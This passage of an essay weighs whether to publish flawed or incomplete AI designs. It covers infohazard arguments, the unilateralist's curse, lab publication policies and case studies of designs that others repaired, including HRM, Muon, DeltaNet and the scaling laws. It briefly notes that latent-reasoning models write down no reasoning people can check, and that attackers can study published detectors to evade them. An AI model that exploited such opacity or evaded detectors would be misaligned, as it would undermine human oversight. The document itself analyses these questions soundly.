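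Critics reply that forced openness would help competitors a great deal. Internal test results, model access and staff who can talk freely would show rivals which research to pursue and help them raise money, and rivals could also train their own models on the models' outputs. Careful companies may keep secrets better than reckless ones, and if so, forced openness would hurt the careful ones most.

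How much competitors gain depends on what the company has to reveal. Arthur Kantrowitz argued in 1989 that open societies end up with better technology than secretive ones. According to *Thoughts on the Weapon of Openness*, he defined openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions". The public needs to know what a system can do, how its developers tested it and what safeguards it has, but rarely needs the training algorithm. A post from the Future of Life Institute likewise distinguishes technical information, such as papers and code, from strategic information, such as goals and forecasts, and recommends deciding about each separately.

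The oversight argument hardly applies to somebody working alone on a flawed design, who has no dangerous project for the public to oversee. Getting outside criticism is probably the best reason to show such a design to somebody, though private readers may be enough.

### Should everyone know?

In *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, the LessWrong user MadHatter (2023) argued for much more openness. MadHatter assumed that a secret known to two people will eventually get out, and that nothing is very dangerous once everyone knows how it works. MadHatter concluded that a secret only some people know is mostly a way for them to gain power, and that anyone who thinks at least one other person knows a dangerous idea should warn the government and then tell everyone.

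Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked about someone who discovers an easy way to make deadly new viruses with widely available equipment. Health authorities might tell this person that they had worked on pandemic defence for decades and had no solution coming soon. Byrnes saw no reason to publish the recipe after any delay. MadHatter first suggested waiting the 90 days that computer security researchers often allow before publishing a vulnerability, then said they would wait as long as the authorities asked, provided the authorities were acting in good faith. MadHatter finally settled on 90 days "plus or minus a few decades", which concedes most of Byrnes's point. Byrnes was happy to tell the public that such research exists and why it matters, and objected only to giving millions of people the means to do it.

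MadHatter predicted that human-level AI would arrive within months if everybody released everything they knew. If that were true, people who want more time would have a strong reason to keep their designs private. Keeping a design secret would give them three more years even if it leaked after that.

A comment under *My Mental Model of Infohazards* offered a more careful version. The commenter argued that some information reliably leads to catastrophe and some is dangerous but manageable, and that one person can't tell which is which. The commenter thought that if the first kind existed humanity was doomed anyway, so people should act as if they had the second kind and report it to somebody who could prepare. That seems too quick, because delaying a catastrophe is useful and might allow time to find a defence, but the advice to report first is sensible. MadHatter's rule also doesn't apply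 to a design that only its author knows, as is usually the case when an idea is new and doesn't work yet.

### Open early, closed later

Bostrom expected openness to do a little good in the short run by spreading existing techniques, but only a little because so many were already public. In the long run he worried more about a closer race than about faster progress. If everyone has the same algorithms, only compute and data separate the competitors, and more of them stay near the front. As in the k-ideas model, a careful leader would then lose the extra time it needs for safety work.

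Openness also gives a small group a better chance of being the first to build an advanced system, if it can get enough compute. In a closed field, each group must make every discovery itself, which gives large groups a disproportionate advantage. In an open field, groups can build on each other's ideas, so the winner may be whoever adds the last insight. If a published design lacks only one part, a small group could win by supplying it.

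Publishing might bring short-run benefits without much long-run harm if dangerous AI is far off. A design would then have spread by the final stage even if it weren't published now, so publishing it does little to make the race closer at the end. In an early email quoted by Willison (2024), OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever similarly argued that sharing everything was right in the short run because it helped recruitment, but that it would make sense to become less open as advanced AI got closer. It was much easier to assume that dangerous AI was far off when Bostrom wrote in 2017 than it is in 2026. A developer who plans to stop sharing its work later also can't use openness to assure rivals that they will benefit too.

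Some people would count faster progress as a benefit. Bostrom noted that almost 1% of the population dies each year, so anyone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want superintelligence sooner, since it could cure disease. People who give equal weight to future generations have more reason to accept a delay that lowers the risk of extinction. A flawed design that is unlikely to be fixed does almost nothing to speed up superintelligence or to lower the risk of extinction.

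### Publishing results without the design

Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it didn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about goals and plans. He expected openness about capabilities to have mixed effects and was most worried about sharing science and code. A developer can follow this ranking only if it can publish one kind of information without the others.

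In August 2023, ARC Evals published some of its tests of GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts and the details of the agents it had built. It also reported how many agents completed each task, which made it harder for companies to compete for the best score. Christiano thought ARC Evals should eventually share much more. One reader of his post took it to mean that test results and methods for prompting models or building agents were fine to share, but techniques for training the underlying models were not.

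A researcher with a flawed design can similarly report the flaw without publishing the rest of the design. In the earlier example of a memory for language models, the researcher could report that models fail to choose useful notes but leave out how to store and search them. Safety researchers would learn about a limit of current systems, although rivals would also learn which problem to work on next.

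## Deciding case by case, and the facts in dispute

A researcher who reports a design's flaw but keeps the rest private is partly publishing and partly withholding. People who favour deciding case by case expect many good decisions to combine the two, and they want a way to tell which papers, or parts of papers, are safe to release. Shevlane and Dafoe proposed comparing how much a publication would help attackers, who would misuse the knowledge, with how much it would help defenders, who would protect people from that misuse.

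### Attackers and defenders

Publishing research does little for attackers who could discover the same knowledge themselves or would get it from other attackers. It also does little for those who can't use it, because they don't read research or would still need a lot of money and further knowledge to do any harm. But attackers can sometimes use even defensive research, for example by studying a published detector to learn how to evade it.

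Defenders also gain only if the knowledge is new to them and they can use it. Their gain also depends on how many more people would work on a defence after the publication, whether a good defence is possible, and how hard it would be to get people to adopt it.

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They think authors should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This seems right for a conference or a large company, because if everyone in a field thinks their own paper changes nothing, the field will publish everything. It is less convincing for a single author with no influence over others. If another group is going to post the same design next week, keeping it private delays its release by a week at most.

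Readers gain most from a publication when they are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Suppose that publishing a design raises the chance of building a working system from zero to 2% for a hobbyist, from 10% to 50% for a mid-sized company and from 85% to 95% for a leading laboratory. The company gains 40 percentage points, the laboratory 10 and the hobbyist 2.

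If the design is incomplete, the zone moves towards the strongest groups, because a reader must be able to supply the missing part. Those groups are also the most likely to have had the idea already, so an ordinary idea with a part missing helps almost nobody. But the strongest laboratories may gain a lot from an idea that only a handful of people in the world could have had.

### Why openness protects less in AI

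In computer security, publishing a vulnerability often helps defenders. The software's maker can usually write a patch within weeks that fully fixes the problem, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Physical locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building.

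Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse tends to be more like the locks, because it often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals once used generated speech to imitate a chief executive over the phone. The trick worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Automatic detection helps only partly. When the developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, removed the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Detecting fake voices might also require monitoring everyone's calls.

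In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. AI models have since become good at finding software vulnerabilities, which defenders can patch, so the contrast between the two fields is now less sharp. Shevlane and Dafoe also left out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress, which could outweigh a loss of security.

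Their main subject was deliberate misuse, but they suggested that similar reasoning applies to people who use a technology carelessly. Careless use is closer to the worry about designs for more capable systems. When the danger comes from a defect in the technology itself, the author may be able to fix the defect before publishing.

### An incomplete design, worked through

The memory design described earlier covers storing and searching a model's notes, but not training the model to choose what to write. The risk here comes from developers who would build the system carelessly, and the defenders are safety researchers.

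Large developers could probably work out the storage and search themselves, so they would gain little. Smaller groups would learn more, but few of them could find the missing training method or pay for the experiments. Safety researchers could use the paper as it stands by choosing the notes by hand and studying how a model behaves when it remembers months of work. Developers could probably also build a fairly cheap defence by having a second system read the notes and flag anything suspicious. On these assumptions, the paper helps defenders more.

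An author could reach the same verdict just because the system doesn't work yet, which is a bad reason. When OpenAI partly withheld the text generator GPT-2 in 2019, some people objected that its output was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, but later research soon began to fix that. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging a paper by the family of methods likely to follow from it. For the memory design, that means assuming somebody will find the training method.

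The design still looks fairly safe to publish on that assumption, because storage and search were never the hard part. A table showing how much better the model does with hand-picked notes looks riskier, because it would show developers that the missing method is worth a lot of effort to find. The author might do best to publish the design without the table.

The case for publishing is weaker for the proof-reward design with the wrong sign. A skilled reader only has to correct the sign, and safety researchers gain little from the formula. Unless large developers already know the method, publishing it mostly helps them build more capable systems.

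Careful people could easily disagree about any of these answers, and Shevlane and Dafoe give no weights for combining them. Their framework is probably better for finding where people disagree than for settling the matter.

### What to release, when and to whom

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, distinguish what an author releases from when and to whom they release it. They also ask when each kind of release is suitable, what process should govern the decision, who should take part, and who should manage and pay for it. Researchers already make many of these choices for practical or commercial reasons. They often leave out data or code needed for a straightforward replication, and few always publish a complete system that others can run.

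The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofit groups, lists some options. Authors can publish an insight without the code, or publish code that trains a model on one processor but not code that scales up to hundreds. They can set a release date in advance, or wait until another group is close to the same result. They can also share the work only with chosen experts or with people who ask for access.

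Waiting seems especially useful for a flawed design, because the author can use the time to find out whether it has a small bug or is wrong altogether. Authors who fear losing credit could publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the paper. The hash reveals essentially nothing about the contents, but authors can use it later to prove that the paper existed when they published the hash.

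Releasing only some parts of a design can fail. In one scenario imagined by the Partnership on AI, an organisation misjudges which parts of its research are safe to release, and a student rebuilds the whole system from them. The danger is greater when an author has removed a part from a working design than when the author never had that part, because readers may then know that a solution exists. Otherwise, they could search for years for something impossible.

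### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that when the least cautious person decides for everyone, too much gets published even if everyone means well. Suppose that publishing a design would be harmful, that N people have it, and that each independently has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is:

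P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the probability P that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The design will probably become public even though each person is usually right.

The formula holds only if people make mistakes independently. Colleagues who read the same forums tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten always agreed, the chance would be only 10%, so the true figure is probably between 10% and the formula's result.

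People can also misjudge whether a flawed design can be made to work. Among ten people with the same half-working idea, the one most likely to publish may be the one most convinced it is hopeless. That person may have noticed something the others missed, or may understand the idea least.

One remedy is to demand stronger evidence before publishing. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much stronger it should be when the value of publishing varies about as much as people's errors in estimating it. Someone deciding alone should publish whenever their estimate is above zero. If two people can publish, each should wait for an estimate about 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and if four can, each should wait for an estimate one standard deviation above zero.

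A majority vote would work even better. In the example with ten people, the chance that at least six wrongly approve is about one in 7,000. But the ten may not know who the others are, and finding them could mean describing the idea to people who don't have it. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest imagining the vote, and publishing only if most of the others would probably agree.

### How many people to ask

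Asking even one other person makes a mistaken release much less likely. Suppose each of the ten authors shows the design to a different reader, who also has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and publishes only if the reader approves. Each author's chance of a mistaken release falls to 1%, and the chance that at least one of the ten publishes falls from 65% to just under 10%. If each author needs approval from two such readers, that chance falls to about 1%.

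Every reader can also leak the design. Conjecture calculated that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all of a company's secrets, there is only a 21% chance that all 30 will. For two people, it would be about 90%. One or two readers therefore provide most of the protection with a small part of the risk, as long as they judge independently. An author should probably choose someone outside their own circle and ask for that person's verdict before giving their own.

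Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. If ten people must all approve a harmless paper and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 65% chance that somebody blocks it.

### Has acting alone mostly been good?

Bostrom and colleagues admitted that history doesn't clearly support their advice. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. The post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue that acting alone has usually been beneficial.

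Bostrom and colleagues replied that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggested that scholars in the past were too deferential and so benefited from a push to act alone, whereas scientists today win prizes for being original and first. The historical objection also seems fairly weak for flawed AI designs, because someone who publishes a broken design against everyone's advice usually has much less of importance to tell the public than Ellsberg did.

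Another post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, objects that people wrongly treat the curse as affecting every kind of agent. Bostrom and colleagues largely agree. In their model, a sufficiently rational person allows for the chance of being the most optimistic in the group and needs no vote. But they doubt that real people can do this calculation reliably, so they also propose simpler rules.

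### Rules that organisations use

Under Conjecture's internal policy, each project is secret, private or public. Staff can share a secret project only with people on a written list, and a private one only with certain groups, such as another alignment organisation. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret. A private project can become public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree.

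In one example from Conjecture's guidance, staff may openly discuss an idea that would help alignment and has only a very small chance of improving capabilities. If they have any doubt about that chance, they should consult the project's leader or the person in charge of the policy. Conjecture has no specific rule for designs that their authors believe are flawed, but this example suggests that a hopeless idea could circulate if it helped alignment, while one with a fixable bug would probably start as secret. This distinction seems sensible, but it depends on staff being able to tell the two apart.

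Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) has six recommendations, addressed to researchers, research leaders and publishers:

- Authors should report what their work contributes, what consequences it could have and how much compute it used.
- Researchers should discuss possible consequences with each other as a normal part of their work.
- Research leaders should review those consequences early in a project.
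- Leaders should also praise people who point out risks.
- Conferences and journals should check how seriously authors have considered the consequences.
- Papers that might be too risky to publish should go to a separate group of experts.

The Partnership on AI wants more scrutiny for larger contributions, and its list of higher-risk work includes radical departures from common architectures. It would use redaction and staged release only in rare cases. It also warns that authors might understate their contribution to avoid scrutiny. Researchers with a flawed design could do this honestly by saying that it doesn't work.

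None of the six recommendations deals with flawed designs. The separate review could easily miss them because it offers ways to publish risky papers that otherwise meet the standard for acceptance. Ordinary peer reviewers would probably reject a design with a serious error before anyone looked for a safer way to release it, and the author could then post it online unchanged.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recommends extra pages for negative results and an index of them, so that researchers know what others have already tried. This would make research more efficient, including dangerous capability research, because an accurate report of failure keeps rivals from trying an approach that doesn't work. The institute also proposes a record of papers that publishers rejected as too risky, with details such as each paper's subfield and its authors'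 institutions. If that record were public, it could show people where to look for dangerous ideas.

### What the large laboratories do now

Google DeepMind has tightened its publication rules for commercial reasons. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The changes made it harder to publish work that could reveal valuable techniques or weaknesses in its products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

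The reported rules concern a paper's value to competitors, not whether its ideas are right. A reviewer applying them to a flawed design would presumably hold it back if it showed which direction the company found promising, or if the flaw also affected a product. A six-month embargo would remove the whole benefit to a competitor six months from the same idea, but only delay it for one who was years away.

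DeepMind may have lost some staff because of its secrecy. Nolan reports that in 2022–23 the company's share of hires for research and advanced engineering across Europe, Africa and the Middle East was 49%, but that by 2025–26 it was only 18.6%. Zeki Data, which collected the figures, thinks the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers. But rivals were also offering large pay packages, and many staff disliked the shift from open-ended research to products, so the figures don't measure how much the rules mattered.

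Many newer AI companies publish very little. The Chinese news article *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) describes a study of all 317 private AI companies that had reached a valuation above $1 billion between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never led a scientific paper. At OpenAI, which had about 4,500 employees, only eight people had led five or more papers. The study didn't count blog posts and technical reports, which many of these companies prefer, so it overstates how secretive they are.

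Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they worried about revealing trade secrets. Whittlestone and Ovadya had warned that laboratories might use the danger of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. They thought established institutions for deciding what to publish would make this harder.

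### Limits by law or treaty

Voluntary rules don't bind people who reject them, so some researchers want legal limits. In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team proposed an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of AI training.

A law in one country might achieve little. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse reappears when each country decides for itself, because the most optimistic government allows the research. A treaty could solve that problem, but a single government can block one that needs every country's approval.

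Legal secrecy also conflicts with free speech. United States policy treats some information about nuclear weapons as "born secret", or classified by default. The Partnership on AI notes that some people think a restriction this broad may be unconstitutional. A similar rule for AI would affect far more people, since anyone can write down an idea for a training method. It could also concentrate power in the few laboratories and governments allowed to continue.

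Flawed designs make such a law harder to write. If it covered research by subject, it would apply to a beginner's broken design as well as a laboratory's working one, and officials would have to police blog posts. If it limited only the size of training runs, it would not apply to a design that exists only on paper. Lawmakers could exempt designs that don't work, but authors often can't tell whether someone else could make theirs work.

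### The facts in dispute

Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that most disagreements about openness come from different beliefs about its risks, about whether restrictions work, and about how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. For incomplete and flawed designs, the choice between withholding, publishing and deciding case by case depends mostly on five facts:

- **How often others repair flawed designs.** People who would withhold think repair is common enough to matter, while people who would publish point to the many ideas that nobody ever uses. They don't have to disagree by much. In the earlier model, the difference between a 10% and a 20% chance of repair can decide whether publication slows progress or speeds it up.
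- **Who is able to repair them.** If only a few leading laboratories can, publishing an ordinary idea changes little because they probably have it already. If a student with a modest budget can finish the design, many more people are in the Goldilocks zone.
- **Whether holding back a part buys time.** Leaving out a part that readers can replace in two weeks achieves almost nothing. If they need a year and defenders need six months to prepare, it could prevent most of the harm.
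- **Who gains from disclosure.** The same paper might help a careless developer catch up, show safety researchers a problem they can work on, or do both. Case-by-case decisions are worth the trouble only if this balance varies between papers and authors can predict it.
- **What secrecy does to later research.** Secrecy might slow down everyone who lacks the idea, or mainly slow down the people keeping it, who get less criticism and take longer to find their mistakes. If a dangerous project is the one keeping the secret, those undiscovered mistakes could delay it or make the system it builds less safe.

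## Flawed AI designs that others repaired, and those that led nowhere

Past cases can partly show how often other people repair flawed designs, because machine learning researchers publish so many of their methods that anyone can look up what became of a design. Four well-known designs from 2020 to 2025 had a serious gap or error, and in each case somebody else fixed it, four months to more than three years later. These cases are poor evidence of how common repair is, though, because people forget the designs that never worked.

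### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Sapient, an AI company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a neural network that solves puzzles such as Sudokus and mazes. It has 27 million weights, whereas large language models can have hundreds of billions. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) likened the model's structure to the brain's. A slow module plans, a fast module works out the details, and the two pass results back and forth before the model answers. An outer loop then feeds their results back into the model up to 16 times to improve the answer.

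HRM attracted a lot of attention because it scored about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that were easy for people and hard for AI. DeepSeek R1, a language model about 25,000 times as large, scored 15.8%.

Ten weeks later, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reported the benchmark organisers' tests of the public code on puzzles that aren't available online. HRM scored 32%, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. When the organisers replaced the two modules that form the hierarchy in HRM's title with an ordinary transformer (the architecture behind most language models) of the same size, the score fell by only about five percentage points. The outer loop, which the HRM paper barely documented, mattered far more. Allowing one round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

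In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) also found an error in HRM's training method. A neural network learns by tracing its mistakes back through the steps of its calculation and adjusting its weights. To save memory, HRM traces them through only the last two of its six steps. A theorem justifies this shortcut if the calculation has reached a fixed point, where another step would change nothing. But HRM assumes it has reached one after only four steps. Plots in HRM's own paper show that even a much longer calculation hadn't fully settled.

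Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, dropped the assumption and traced mistakes through a whole round of steps. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) also replaces the two modules with one smaller network, which repeatedly updates a draft answer and a separate record of its reasoning. It came out four months after HRM and scored higher on all four tests.

| Test | HRM, published score | HRM, ARC Prize's hidden puzzles | TRM |
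| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sudoku-Extreme | 55.0% | not tested | 87.4% |
| Maze-Hard | 74.5% | not tested | 85.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3% | 32% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0% | 2% | 7.8% |

The Sudoku score comes from a variant with 5 million weights that couldn't solve any of the mazes. The other three scores come from a version with 7 million weights, which got 74.7% on Sudokus. Most of the improvement on Sudokus depends on the corrected training method. Putting the old shortcut back cut the score from 87.4% to 56.5%, almost exactly HRM's score, while undoing any other single change lowered it by less than 14 points.

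The repair was also cheap. Each Sudoku run used one graphics processor, usually for less than 36 hours, and the ARC-AGI runs used four of a more powerful type for about three days. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, three days on four processors costs less than $900.

In January 2026, *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* reported a further repair. It confirmed that HRM violates its fixed-point assumption and found that HRM tends to stick with the first fixed point it reaches, even if that point corresponds to a wrong answer, which amounts to guessing. Fixing these flaws produced an "Augmented HRM" that performed much better.

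ARC Prize gave TRM first place in its 2025 paper awards, and *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (September 2026) describes a growing family of similar models. These models seem to have had little effect on leading systems so far. HRM works only on puzzles whose identification codes it saw during training. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) traced part of TRM's score to running it on many altered copies of each puzzle and taking the most common answer. When TRM came out, a system built on the language model Grok 4 had already scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1.

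If the approach does spread to general-purpose systems, it could make them harder to oversee. These models refine hidden numbers and never write down their reasoning. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* notes that people therefore lose the easiest way to check that reasoning.

### The Muon optimizer

An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's weights after each batch of training examples. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for large language models. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) proposed a replacement in *Muon*, a blog post with public code.

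The weights in one layer of a network form a matrix, and so does each proposed update to them. A matrix can be split into separate directions, each with a strength. In a typical update, a few directions are much stronger than the rest, so the model learns mainly along those. Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal. In symbols, it replaces the update UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths, with UVᵀ.

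Calculating this exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it by applying the following formula to the strengths five times:

f(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

The strength of a weak direction rises from 0.1 to 0.34 after one application and 0.99 after two, then stays between about 0.7 and 1.1. The calculation uses only matrix multiplication and addition, which graphics processors do very quickly.

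In October 2024 the optimizer Muon broke the record in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, improving the speed by 35%. Training a model with 1.5 billion weights on eight processors took 10 hours with Muon and 13.3 with AdamW. But the blog post describing Muon said nobody knew whether it would work for models with more than 20 billion weights, or whether a large cluster of processors could share the calculation efficiently, so the design was incomplete for the companies that stood to gain most from it.

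In February 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI supplied much of what was missing. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) found that Muon's advantage shrank in longer training runs on larger models. The weights kept growing until they exceeded the range that the computer's number format could represent precisely. Moonshot solved this with weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

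Muon also changed weights by different amounts depending on the shape of the matrix. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical change to a weight is 1/√max(A, B), which is about 0.031 for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and 0.008 for a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix. Moonshot removed this difference by multiplying each update by √max(A, B), and then by 0.2 to match the size of AdamW's updates. It also wrote a version of Muon that could run across many processors.

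Moonshot added weight decay to Muon and adjusted the size of its updates. With these changes, Muon needed about 52% as much compute as AdamW for the same result. Moonshot used it to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights, and released the code. Other researchers were making the same two changes at about the same time, so the fixes would probably have appeared soon without Moonshot.

A new fault appeared at the next scale, in a test model with 53 billion weights. Some of the scores that a transformer uses to decide which words to attend to rose above 1,000, high enough to make training unstable. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the solution, QK-Clip. Whenever the highest score S in one part of the model exceeds 100, the method shrinks the two sets of weights that produce it, usually by multiplying each set by √(100/S). If S is 400, it halves both sets, which brings the score down to 100.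 Moonshot then trained Kimi K2, with about a trillion weights, on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) without any sudden jumps in its error.

Muon went from a blog post to a trillion-weight model in well under a year. Moonshot could repair the method without a correct theory of it, and its users still disagree about why it works. *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa et al., 2026) found that setting the strengths of an update's directions at random, or inverting them so that weak directions become strong, worked just as well as making them equal, as Muon does.

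### DeltaNet

A transformer compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the work. Linear transformers avoid this by keeping a memory of fixed size. The memory is a matrix S, and for each token the model stores a value v under a key k:

S_new = S + vkᵀ

To look up a value, the model multiplies the memory S by the value's key. The model can only add to this memory, so if it stores a new value under a key of length one that already has a value, a lookup returns the sum of the two. Once a text has more tokens than the memory has dimensions, different keys also interfere with each other.

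Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, replaced the addition with a correction:

S_new = S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ

Here Sk is what the memory currently returns for the key, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes for each token. After the update, looking up the same key gives (1 − β) times the old value plus β times the new one, so setting β to 1 overwrites the old value completely. The correction rule dates from 1960, and the idea of one network programming another network's memory dates from the early 1990s.

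This design, called DeltaNet, did well in small tests, but there was no fast way to train it. Each correction depends on the memory left by the previous one, so the original program had to go through a text one token at a time. This was slow on graphics processors, which are fast only when they can do many calculations at once.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, supplied the missing algorithm three years and four months later. They showed that the memory after any token is a plain sum of terms uᵢkᵢᵀ, where:

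uᵢ = βᵢ(vᵢ − Σⱼ₍ⱼ₎ uⱼ(kⱼ · kᵢ)), with the sum running over all earlier tokens j

A program can therefore work out the effect of many corrections without writing out the whole memory after each one. The researchers divided each text into chunks, usually of 64 or 128 tokens, did most of the work within each chunk in parallel, and passed the memory only from one chunk to the next. With chunks of 64, a text of 8,192 tokens needs 128 sequential steps instead of 8,192. The key mathematics was an existing method for multiplying a special kind of matrix.

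The MIT-led team then trained a DeltaNet with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. It beat Mamba and GLA, two other designs meant to handle long texts with little computation. Combinations of DeltaNet and ordinary attention also beat strong transformers. The team put its code in a public library.

Large developers soon adopted the idea. In September 2025, Alibaba used Gated DeltaNet, a 2025 version that can also let old memories fade, in its open-weight model Qwen3-Next. Moonshot developed its own variant, Kimi Delta Attention, with help from Songlin Yang, the lead author of the 2024 repair. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) lists Gated DeltaNet among a family of efficient designs.

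In July 2026 Kimi (2026), Moonshot's model brand, announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights that uses Kimi Delta Attention and a new version of Muon. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* (codepointer) reports that K3 came fourth of 580 models on an independent index, just behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The report *Kimi K3* (2026) states that K3 uses compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. It attributes the gain to the new architecture and better training recipes and data, but doesn't specify how much comes from the delta rule.

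Kimi K3 is good evidence for withholding incomplete designs, because two such designs became parts of a system close to the frontier. It is harder to say how much sooner the system arrived because they were published. The delta rule was decades old, and several groups were working on more efficient alternatives to attention, so somebody might well have combined the two without the 2021 paper.

### The scaling laws

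In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that a language model's error falls smoothly and predictably as developers add weights, training text and compute. Their formula for dividing a compute budget between model size and training text implied that developers with ten times as much compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large but use only about 1.8 times as much text.

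The core finding was right, but the advice on dividing the compute budget was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers should increase weights and training text at the same rate. Ten times the compute should mean about 3.2 times as many weights and 3.2 times as much text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With about the same compute, it beat DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

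This repair took two years and two months, during which developers used a lot of compute to train models that were too large. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on fewer than two tokens per weight, while Chinchilla was trained on 20. Developers have since raised the ratio further, partly because smaller models cost less to run. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on about 39 tokens per weight, according to figures in *Dion* (2025), a paper on large-scale training.

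As with Muon, the fault was repaired before it was correctly explained. Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that the original study went wrong because it used the same schedule for reducing the size of updates in every run, which made short runs look worse than they should. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al., 2024) found three other causes: the original study left out some of the compute used by a model's last layer, increased the size of updates too slowly at the start of training for small models, and didn't tune the optimizer separately for each model size.

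The Chinchilla paper also contained an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recovered the paper's data from a published graph and refitted one of its three estimates. The original margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The fitting program had stopped before it found the best answer. The corrected estimate agreed with the other two methods, so the advice to developers hardly changed. The error went uncorrected for two years in one of the field's best-known papers, so authors and readers can both miss a mistake for a long time.

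Scaling laws are closer to a training guide than a full design, but they are relevant here because the flawed version probably sped up AI development before anyone repaired it. It gave developers a reason to expect that larger models would work, and they did, though less efficiently than they could have.

### What happens when somebody retests published improvements

Most published improvements never become well known. Narang and colleagues at Google rebuilt many proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase and tested them on the same tasks (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, 2021). Most made no meaningful difference, and those that helped were mostly small changes or ones that researchers had originally developed in that codebase. Two of the small changes, RMSNorm and SwiGLU, are now common in language models, and HRM uses both.

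A change that fails a test like this may still be fixable. The Google team was checking whether published improvements carried over to new settings, and didn't try to fix the ones that failed. But a well-equipped group had looked at many public ideas and found little worth using, which supports Leake's critics, who said that ideas are plentiful and most don't work.

Wen and colleagues (2025) did something similar for optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Earlier papers had claimed that various new optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues carefully tuned ten optimizers and compared them on models with between 130 million and 1.2 billion weights. Weights & Biases' *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, a project report on the study, reported that the best were 30% to 40% ahead of AdamW per training step. The paper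 itself found that the speedup over AdamW shrank from 1.4 times for the smallest models to 1.1 times for the largest.

Many earlier claims of improvement over AdamW were too high because researchers compared their own well-tuned method with a badly tuned AdamW. Jordan and colleagues had made the same complaint in the post that introduced Muon, describing the literature as mostly a graveyard of optimizers that supposedly beat AdamW. They said that people who try to build on such papers waste time and money. Much of this waste seems to fall on small laboratories.

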